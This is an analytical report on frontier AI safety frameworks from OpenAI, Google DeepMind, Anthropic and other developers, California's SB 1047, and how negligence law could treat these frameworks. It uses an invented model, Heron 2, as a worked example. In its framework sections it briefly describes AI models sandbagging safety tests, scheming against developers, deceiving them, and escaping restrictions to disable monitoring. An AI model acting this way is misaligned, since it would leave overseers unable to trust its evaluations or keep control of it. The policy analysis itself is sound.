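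OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also introduced five criteria for choosing which dangers the company tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible, which excludes harms that build up slowly and can still be reversed. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI moved persuasion, which did not, to its usage policies and other rules. Nuclear weapons became a "research category", along with several ways a model might escape control, such as deliberately underperforming on safety tests.

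What a High rating requires depends on the danger:

- For biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have strong security, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.
- For cyberattacks, it must also guard against the model itself misbehaving before it uses the model widely inside the company. A model that could break out of its restrictions could disable the monitoring on which the other safeguards depend.
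- For self-improvement, it needs only strong security. A model reaches High here if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified any as of April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

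The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated the danger that remained after safeguards and allowed OpenAI to release a model only if that rating was medium or lower. The second version applies its thresholds to what the model can do without safeguards, as Anthropic's policy does. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

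OpenAI's staff write a report that lists the ways a harm could happen and the safeguards against each, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk. The evidence might show that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitors catch abusers in time, or that only vetted people have access.

### Google DeepMind and the RAND security levels

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and had reached version 3.0 by December 2025. The company calls the framework's thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it works out the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

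The second version of Google DeepMind's framework covered two broad dangers: people misusing a model and a model deceiving its developers. Version 3.0, as METR quotes it, adds large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. It also sets exploratory levels for a model that can reason about its own situation well enough to undermine human control. One of these levels applies when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out the model undermining control, even by monitoring its written reasoning.

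Google DeepMind expresses its security requirements in levels that follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels by the attackers that a company's defences would probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Where Google DeepMind recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
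| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders | A model that has substantially sped up AI progress |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | A model that can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | |

The scale describes the result that security should achieve, such as stopping organised criminals, so it remains useful as criminals improve and a list of specific measures, such as encryption and access badges, would go out of date. However, nobody can fully confirm that a company achieves that result. An audit can show that the badges work, but a company that has never detected a theft may have missed one.

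Google DeepMind only recommends these levels, and it adds that the whole industry would have to adopt the fourth together. Better security slows researchers down, so a company that adopted level 4 alone might fall behind competitors with weaker security. This worry is reasonable, but it makes the strictest security level in the framework depend on what other companies do.

On this scale, two leading developers chose noticeably different protection against theft for roughly the same danger. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for a model that helps with biological weapons. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is closer to level 3, although it has fallen short of that since the company excluded insiders with access to the weights from the threats it covers.

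### A novice and a biological weapon

All three companies have a threshold for a model that helps non-experts make a biological weapon. The wordings look alike at first:

| | Anthropic (CBRN-3) | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind (CBRN uplift 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "uplift" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Who gets it | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
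| For what | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons and deploying them | Creating known biological or chemical threats | The company's reference scenarios |
| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI |

Definitions can differ even within one document. The summary in Anthropic's policy refers to helping someone "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the detailed definition in the appendix covers "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it would meet the second definition but perhaps not the first. Under the policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer settles unintended ambiguities like this one.

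A hypothetical Northlake model, Heron 2, illustrates how the wordings work in practice. In the company's trial, science graduates who used only the internet got 24% of the essential steps right, those with Heron 2 got 51%, and none of their plans would have worked.

#### The threat

The three companies have similar fears. Very few people can make a biological weapon and even fewer want to, but a model that teaches the skill would greatly increase the number who can. Anthropic adds that it sees no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. It imagines an attacker who has money and up to a year, but starts with no specialised knowledge. OpenAI expects terrorists to attack more often with known agents, and reserves its Critical level for new agents as dangerous as the worst existing ones.

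#### The test

Anthropic has a confidential list of abilities it is concerned about and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. According to METR, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, included how much the model helped novices and whether it could acquire pathogens with little human help. OpenAI's tests cover each stage of an attack, from the idea to acquiring, multiplying, preparing and releasing the agent. They also check whether the model can use outside tools, for example to order ingredients online. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and can add slower studies, including work in a real laboratory.

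Heron 2's scores are hard to interpret under any of these schemes. Suppose an attack needs ten independent steps, and the attacker gets each one right with the average probability from the trial. With the internet alone, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.24^10, about one in 1.6 million. With Heron 2 it is 0.51^10, about one in 840. Heron 2 makes success nearly 1,900 times more likely, but the attacker will still almost certainly fail. Whether that is "significant" help depends on whether it is judged by the ratio or by the result, and none of the three wordings specifies which to use. The calculation is simplified, since real steps are not independent and people who fail can try again.

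The baselines are also a problem because volunteers today cannot use the internet of 2021 or 2023. Anthropic concedes that its comparison is hard to make in practice. The current internet contains a good deal of AI-written text, so a control group that uses it will probably do better than the official baseline, and the trial will understate the model's effect. A fixed date is still useful, because if a company compared each model with the tools available just before it, every model might look like a small improvement even if the total improvement were large.

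#### The trigger

Anthropic puts the burden of proof on itself as the developer. Northlake's staff could not rule out that Heron 2 had crossed the threshold, so under Anthropic's rule the company would have to treat the model as if it had.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has more freedom, because it uses "holistic judgment" to decide from the test results whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs more study. The group could well call Heron 2 High. It could also reason that a High model has to *enable* a novice to create a threat, and that sixty plans that would all have failed do not show that Heron 2 does. The same evidence could therefore lead one company to apply the safeguards and the other to run more tests.

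Applying Google DeepMind's wording requires more information than a trial can supply, because expected harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much harm a success would do. If ten groups a year attempted the ten-step attack and a success killed 10,000 people, expected deaths would rise from less than one a year to about 120, equivalent to a 1.2% chance each year of 10,000 deaths. It is unclear whether "severe scale" refers to the 120 expected deaths or the 10,000 deaths from a successful attack. Heron 2 might be cleared under the first reading but probably not under the second.

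#### The safeguards and the final decision

Once the companies agree that a model has crossed the threshold, they use much the same kinds of safeguards as Northlake did. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has met the ASL-3 standards, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body reviews a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The company may release the model if the case shows that the company has reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level".

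None of them states that level as a probability. Northlake could honestly describe Heron 2's red-teaming as sufficient while a cautious expert honestly disagreed. In 2023 the British government had asked for thresholds that different observers with the same information would agree on. The words "significantly" and "meaningful" at the start of the process, and "sufficiently" and "acceptable" at the end, do not secure that agreement.

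Numerical thresholds would not solve the problem by themselves. METR's survey includes one company that used them, xAI, which will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions on biology and chemistry. That is easy to check, but if a model answers exactly 1 in 20, and each new phrasing of a question has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 phrasings has a 64% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). The threshold also measures only how often the model refuses, not whether its answers would help anyone build a weapon.

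Vague words can still be useful in court, where judges and juries regularly apply terms like "reasonable" and can hear experts from both sides. But under a safety framework, the company applies such terms to its own product, before any harm occurs and usually without publishing all the evidence.

### If a rival is less careful

Both Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to weaken their safeguards in response to a competitor. Anthropic had limited this to emergencies in 2023, but by version 2.2 of its policy the exception was much wider. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

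OpenAI wrote a tighter clause. Before adjusting its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it and remain more protective than the rival.

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if the same help is freely available elsewhere. Once anyone can download a model that provides instructions for making a pathogen, a filter on ChatGPT mainly inconveniences legitimate biologists. A company that kept its filters might also lose customers to less careful competitors.

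The argument is weaker than it seems because a second unprotected model may be easier to use or more accurate, and may reach people who would never have found the first. Each company can also call its own contribution small, even if the total is large. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but safeguards can be stronger than a very careless competitor's and still be inadequate.

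The clauses are also in tension with the Seoul promise, which makes no exception for competition. Because the companies set the thresholds themselves, a company could answer that the Seoul text let it define them by any relevant risk factor, including what other models already make possible.

OpenAI may not need its clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. It could presumably account for a rival's release there, without the public admission that the clause requires.

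### What the frameworks had in common

METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its March and December 2025 editions each compared twelve companies on the same nine elements. Between those two editions, the number of frameworks with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight. The number with accountability provisions rose from ten to twelve. The counts for capability thresholds and for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests did not change.

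The companies had largely settled on one structure, even though they were competitors and the frameworks were voluntary. METR's method does not measure how demanding each framework is, because a company gets the same credit for a weak provision as for a strong one. Meta, for example, gets credit for securing model weights, but at its highest risk level it promises protection against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which could excuse large gaps in protection. METR wrote in March 2025 that there was "currently no consensus or clear framework" for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

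### Earlier warnings and safety cases

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, proposed two changes to make the frameworks more precise.

Pistillo wanted companies to replace their broad thresholds with "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. His example was scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Testers could look for the simpler abilities that scheming requires one at a time, and companies could act on them before the last one appeared. He suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draw up a preliminary list and that standards organisations then turn it into a formal standard, so that every company would test for the same abilities.

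He also wanted companies to commit to safety cases. A company would prepare one, at a minimum, before continuing to develop a model, before using it internally and before releasing it. If the company could not argue convincingly that the model lacked the dangerous ability or was under control, it would strengthen its safeguards or stop.

Pistillo himself raises objections to both ideas. Researchers may not understand AI well enough to list the right skills, and new abilities may appear faster than committees can agree on them. An international standard typically takes about three years. It might be simpler to agree on the meaning of "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's first framework. He answers that companies could begin with the skills on which experts already agree and leave the formal standard for later.

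The idea works better for some dangers than for others. A scheming model acts alone, so a missing skill stops it. A terrorist who uses a model has his own skills and may have help from someone trained in biology, so the model only has to supply what the group lacks. A list of skills that the *model* must have could therefore give false reassurance. Early triggers would also go off often, because many of the component skills are ordinary. For example, reading a laboratory protocol and correcting its mistakes is useful to biology students as well as attackers.

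Safety cases for AI warrant less confidence than those in aviation or nuclear power, where engineers can support them with long records of failures. Pistillo accepts that cases for AI were still "best-guess" arguments, and in early 2025 no leading developer had published a full one. He cites a researcher who gave companies a less than 20% chance of producing high-assurance cases and thought they were unlikely to stop scaling if they failed. Even so, a written safety case lets readers criticize its assumptions, which a bare verdict of "sufficiently safe" does not. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind required safety cases by name, and Anthropic's written cases borrowed from the same method.

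Chinese organisations were working on similar ideas. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed commitments to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The yellow lines serve much the same purpose as Pistillo's earlier triggers.

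### The other companies' frameworks

Nine more companies had published frameworks by March 2025. The table gives each company's position on biological weapons as METR recorded it in December 2025, and any of them may have revised its framework since.

| Company and framework | Published | Position on biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Acts if a model gives "material uplift" that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
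| Cohere, Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | No threshold; concentrates on risks to business customers |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Acts if a model enables someone with only introductory biology, or helps design much more damaging weapons |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Acts if a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert a new threat |
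| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | Sets out scenarios for low-skilled, high-skilled and well-resourced groups |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | Rates "meaningful uplift" to someone with a science education as high risk, and a much lower barrier for low-skilled people as critical |
| Naver, AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Covers misuse for biochemical weapons, without a capability threshold |
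| NVIDIA, Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Lists CBRN weapons as a possible risk, without a capability threshold |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025; final version by December 2025 | Requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

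## 2024 to 2025: could a framework define reasonable care?

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, while most companies were still writing their frameworks, the California legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required the largest developers to adopt a safety plan of this kind and follow it. If the state sued a developer, the quality of its plan would have counted as evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

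The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to models made by training one of these further, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Northlake's Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and would have been too small.

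The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

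Before training a model of this size, the developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", which closely resembled a company framework. The protocol had to contain, among other things:

- protections that would amount to reasonable care if they worked
- requirements objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them
- a procedure for testing whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
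- the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down
- the procedure for amending the protocol

The developer would have had to implement the protocol "as written", publish a redacted copy, review it every year and, from 2026, get a yearly independent audit. The attorney general could have read the full protocol and sued over violations. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

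Besides following its protocol, the bill would have required the developer to take reasonable care to keep its models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have barred it from releasing a model while such a risk remained. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The bill described all of these factors as "relevant but not conclusive".

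The requirement was somewhat circular, because the protocol had to describe reasonable care, which itself depended partly on the protocol. A court could have avoided this circularity by looking at competitors' protocols and government guidance, but in 2024 there was little official guidance, and competitors' frameworks used the same vague words.

Anthropic had proposed making the protocol's quality a factor in reasonable care. An earlier draft of the bill required testing that gave "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and it let the state seek large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. In a letter to an Assembly committee in July 2024, Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its own policy had taken months to draft, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic wanted the state to let companies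 choose what to put in their protocols, punish them if they lied about them, and hold them responsible if a defect in a protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

The letter also explained why a developer should be held responsible for other people's crimes. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it, but a developer can train an AI model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

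The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, and in August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It argued that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. This position suited Anthropic, which already had a framework and would have kept control of its contents. But the bill would also have exposed the company to more liability if that framework turned out to be poor.

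### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. He wanted federal rules instead. In a letter, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but found "substantial problems" in the amended bill.

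The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the early August draft "troublingly vague" and pointed out that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use. The draft also required company officers to describe their model's risks under penalty of perjury. The firm predicted lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the lists useless. The final bill required a signed statement without mentioning perjury, but the officers still had to assess whether their protocol might fail.

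The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to such worries in his *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care was "the default standard in common law". But enforcement could have come earlier under the bill, because the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer before anyone got hurt, whereas a negligence claim for damages requires an injury.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive models it covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that California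 could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

His point about size has some force, because the bill would not have applied to Heron 2, which might help to write a destructive worm. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. His point about high-risk settings is weaker, since a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous even in an ordinary chat.

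Newsom did not discuss the duty of reasonable care or the use of protocols as evidence of it, so his veto left that idea untested. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires frameworks but does not impose a duty of reasonable care.

### A lawsuit without a special statute

Ordinary negligence law applied to AI developers before SB 1047 and still does. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. There is little or no case law on general-purpose AI models, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about tugboats, supermarkets and radio stations. They also use the Restatement of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarizes American case law. Courts often follow the Restatement, though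 it does not bind them. The section numbers below are from its third edition.

Suppose again that an attacker gets Heron 2 to write a worm, the worm wrecks a hospital's records and equipment, and the hospital sues Northlake. The hospital's lawyers could use Northlake's framework and those of other companies in several ways.

#### Industry custom

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receiver. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the care that is common in an industry. But he wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that it "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be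 its usages".

Section 13 of the Restatement states the general rule. Following an industry's custom is evidence that a defendant was careful, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence that the defendant was careless, but neither is conclusive.

Frameworks therefore probably hurt companies that lag behind more than they help companies that keep up. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. In METR's December 2025 comparison, eleven of twelve developers had provisions to protect model weights. A developer that left its weights unprotected would struggle to explain why. One of the eleven could cite the same figure in its defence, but the hospital could reply that all eleven were doing too little.

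A framework is imperfect evidence of custom because it records what a company has promised to do, and custom depends on what companies actually do. If eleven companies promise strong security but only six provide it, the custom is weaker than it appears from their frameworks.

Kierans and colleagues extend the reasoning of the tugboat case. They argue that voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence law, and use the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, as their example. Its accompanying guidance suggests having a plan to halt an AI system that poses unacceptable risks. Many AI companies appear to have no such plan, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies are already breaching a duty of care unless they have unpublished plans.

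That conclusion is too strong. NIST invites organisations to adapt its framework to their needs, so a court might well accept a different precaution. And even a careless company is not liable for negligence until its carelessness injures someone. Their summary of the tugboat case also describes going without a radio as common practice, but Hand found no settled custom, since some tugs had receivers and others did not. AI developers are similarly divided on plans to halt development, which eight of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had and four did not.

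#### The company's own rules

Suppose Northlake's framework promised two rounds of red-teaming and the company did only one. The hospital would want the jury to see that.

Courts usually allow this kind of evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that the police department's own safety rules were admissible as evidence of what due care required. But in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court limited how juries may use such evidence. A customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that Wal-Mart's employee manual showed what the company recognised as ordinary care. The court ordered a new trial because a company may ask more of its staff than the law does, and it wanted businesses to be able to adopt best practices without those practices becoming legal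 minimums.

Northlake could therefore argue that one round of red-teaming was reasonable and that the second went beyond what reasonable care required. The jury might not believe this argument, particularly if the framework had described the second round as necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

The same principle works against a company that did follow its rules. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. When it burned the cottages down, he argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person. Similarly, Northlake's safeguards would not be reasonable just because its staff sincerely believed they were sufficient.

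#### Breach of a statute

A defendant who breaks a safety law is in a worse position. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a buggy without lights collided with a car at night, and New York's highest court held that the unexcused violation of the lighting law was negligence in itself. Under section 14 of the Restatement, this rule applies if the law was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people that includes the victim. In California, such a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

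If SB 1047 had become law, it would have given legal force to promises that companies wrote themselves. The bill required a developer to implement its protocol "as written", so a developer that skipped a promised round of red-teaming would have violated the statute as well as its own policy.

A victim would still have had to suffer the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a ship's owner had ignored a law requiring pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep into the sea. The plaintiff could not rely on the law because its purpose was to stop disease from spreading. SB 1047 was meant to prevent critical harms, which for most cyberattacks meant at least $500 million in damage. A hospital that had lost $20 million in an isolated attack might have had to rely on ordinary negligence instead.

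#### Misuse by someone else

Northlake would probably argue that the attacker, not Northlake, caused the damage. But Section 19 of the Restatement allows a court to find a defendant careless because its conduct foreseeably combined with someone else's wrongdoing. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced a car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest.

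Other courts have been much less willing to extend liability. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers did not owe a duty of care in marketing and distribution to people whom criminals had shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court was concerned about exposing a whole industry to liability to an enormous number of possible victims. AI developers would probably rely on *Hamilton*. Plaintiffs could respond that a developer running a model on its own servers still controls it and can refuse requests, while a gunmaker has no such control after selling a gun. This argument would be harder to make about a model whose weights anyone can download. Kierans and colleagues prefer a comparison with nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm by third parties if they fail to take adequate security measures.

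A framework helps a plaintiff show foreseeability, because its threat models describe the attacks the company expected. It helps less with factual causation. In *New York Central Railroad v. Grimstad* (1920), a barge captain drowned, and his widow sued because there was no life buoy on board. A federal appeals court ruled against her because nothing showed that a buoy would have saved him. The hospital has a similar problem, because even if Northlake should have done a second round of red-teaming, that round might not have found the jailbreak the attacker used.

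### A safeguard that costs $5 million a year

Most negligence cases come down to whether the defendant should have taken some further precaution. Hand offered a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. If B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is negligent when

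B < P × L.

Precautions rarely eliminate a risk, so the relevant P is how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Section 3 of the Restatement lists the same three factors without the formula, and juries don't usually do a calculation.

The following figures are invented. A company fears a cyberattack that would cause $10 billion in damage. A monitoring system that would make the attack less likely costs $5 million a year.

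- If the system cuts the yearly probability of the attack by 0.2 percentage points, it prevents an expected 0.002 × $10 billion = $20 million in damage a year. That is four times its cost, so a company that leaves it out is negligent.
- If it cuts the probability by 0.01 points, it prevents 0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million a year. The company may reasonably do without it.

The system is worth its price if the reduction is more than 0.05 points, or one chance in 2,000. The company's framework might state that a model with certain hacking skills has crossed a threshold and that monitoring must then be in place. This provides some of the numbers but not others:

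| Number needed | Invented value | What a capability threshold supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | $10 billion | A rough idea, since the threshold names a type of catastrophe and sometimes a minimum size |
| Cost of the safeguard | $5 million a year | Nothing; the figure comes from the company's accounts |
| Probability of the attack without the safeguard | Not stated | Only that it is probably higher than with a weaker model |
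| Reduction in that probability | 0.2 or 0.01 points | Nothing |

The reduction in probability decides the case and is also the hardest number to find. Red-teaming can supply part of it. Suppose tests show that skilled attackers succeed 25% of the time without the monitoring system and 5% of the time with it, so the system lowers their success rate by 20 percentage points. If there is a 1% chance each year that such attackers try, the system cuts the yearly probability of disaster by 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2 percentage points. If the chance is 0.05%, the cut is 0.01 percentage points. The same test results therefore support opposite verdicts depending on how many people want to carry out the attack, which a company's evaluations of its model cannot measure.

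The cost is also open to argument. If the monitoring system wrongly blocks security researchers and they lose work worth $20 million a year, its total burden is $25 million, and even the larger reduction doesn't justify it.

The calculation also shows why a company might ignore the law's incentives. If the company is worth $1 billion, it cannot pay more than that in damages, so cutting the risk by 0.2 percentage points saves it at most 0.002 × $1 billion = $2 million a year in expected damages. The company therefore loses money by buying the safeguard, even though the safeguard is worth $20 million a year to everyone else.

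### Whether legal weight would improve frameworks

Frameworks could help courts with technical questions. Judges and juries seldom know much about jailbreaks, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the leading experts often have close professional and social ties to AI companies. A framework at least records what a company considered necessary before it faced a lawsuit. It can settle some questions of fact, such as whether Northlake did the testing it had promised, but not whether that testing was enough if the framework only calls for "sufficient" testing. SB 1047 was meant to solve this by making requirements objective and checkable, though Anthropic warned that too much precision would lock the industry into poor practices.

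Companies might respond to legal liability by promising less, for example by replacing "we will" with "we aim to" in their frameworks. The risk is greatest if courts look only at whether a company kept its promises, because then the safest framework is one that promises nothing. SB 1047 reduced this incentive by also making the protocol's quality relevant, along with how it compared with competitors' protocols. If every company weakened its protocol at once, the comparison would not help, but a court could still follow *The T.J. Hooper* and find that the whole industry had failed to take reasonable care.

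Companies also loosen frameworks without pressure from the courts. In May 2025, when Anthropic had no statutory duty of this kind, it removed insiders with access to model weights from the threats its security standard covered. Leaving frameworks voluntary does not prevent such changes, though legal liability might encourage more of them.

A more serious worry, raised by Van der Merwe and colleagues, is that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, since a plaintiff might later use the records to prove negligence. Northlake's trial with sixty science graduates, for example, would be strong evidence for a plaintiff in a case about a biological attack. Legislators could require such tests or make careful testing count in a company's favour. SB 1047 did both, requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them and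 treating the rigour of the investigation as evidence of reasonable care.

People also disagree about whether a vague duty deters more than a precise one. A company that has met a precise rule gains nothing legally by doing more. Under a vague standard, each extra precaution lowers the chance that a jury will find the company careless, so a cautious company may do more than the law requires. The legal scholar Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee showed in the 1980s that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead companies to take too much care or too little.

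Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a version of the winner's curse in frontier AI. In an auction, the most optimistic bidder tends to win and overpay. Similarly, if each AI company acts on its own estimate of the risk, the one that most underestimates the risk will deploy its model most eagerly. A vague duty does little to restrain a company that is sure it has complied. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore want regulators to require certain precautions from every developer of sufficiently powerful models, whatever the developer believes about the risk.

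A legislature could remove the uncertainty with a safe harbour for companies that follow an approved framework. This is the strongest sense in which a framework could define reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think such safe harbours might balance innovation and safety. But they worry that companies would have less reason to exceed the approved measures, and that safety practices would stop improving while the field is still young. If a company wrote its own framework and nobody else had to approve it, a safe harbour would let the company set the limits of its own liability.

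### From principles to rules

Reasonable care is a principle, in Schuett and colleagues' terms. A rule would be more like a requirement to fine-tune models with human feedback, a common training method that may not stay common. Schuett and colleagues want the law to move from principles to rules over time, but they think the right level of detail can differ between requirements. A legislature therefore has to ask how specific each requirement can be and who should write the details.

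Their case rests on the assumptions that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are in the best position to improve those practices but have interests that differ from the public's, and that frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty.

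Most of this was plausible in 2024, and Anthropic broadly agreed with it in its letters. Anthropic thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. Andreessen Horowitz would have disputed the last assumption, at least for start-ups, because it thought SB 1047 would burden small companies that could not afford the lawyers.

The assumption about regulators matters most for the use of frameworks in court. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and outside experts to watch closely how developers apply the principles, and they want governments to build up expertise urgently. Negligence law provides the principle but not this supervision. A judge and jury who may never have seen an AI evaluation assess the company's practices, and only after the harm. Many cases also settle without producing a precedent, so courts would turn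 the principle into rules very slowly.

As SB 1047 went through the legislature, it changed to leave more of the meaning of reasonable care to the courts. The July draft would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to define standards. Anthropic argued that such an agency would lack first-hand experience and might get the standards wrong, and the legislature removed it. The final bill still required audits and set up a nine-member board to approve changes to the compute thresholds.

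Some requirements can be precise from the beginning, which makes compliance easier to judge, but people can still disagree about whether they are good rules. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Anthropic objected that so short a deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident, and proposed 15 days.

### Approval before deployment

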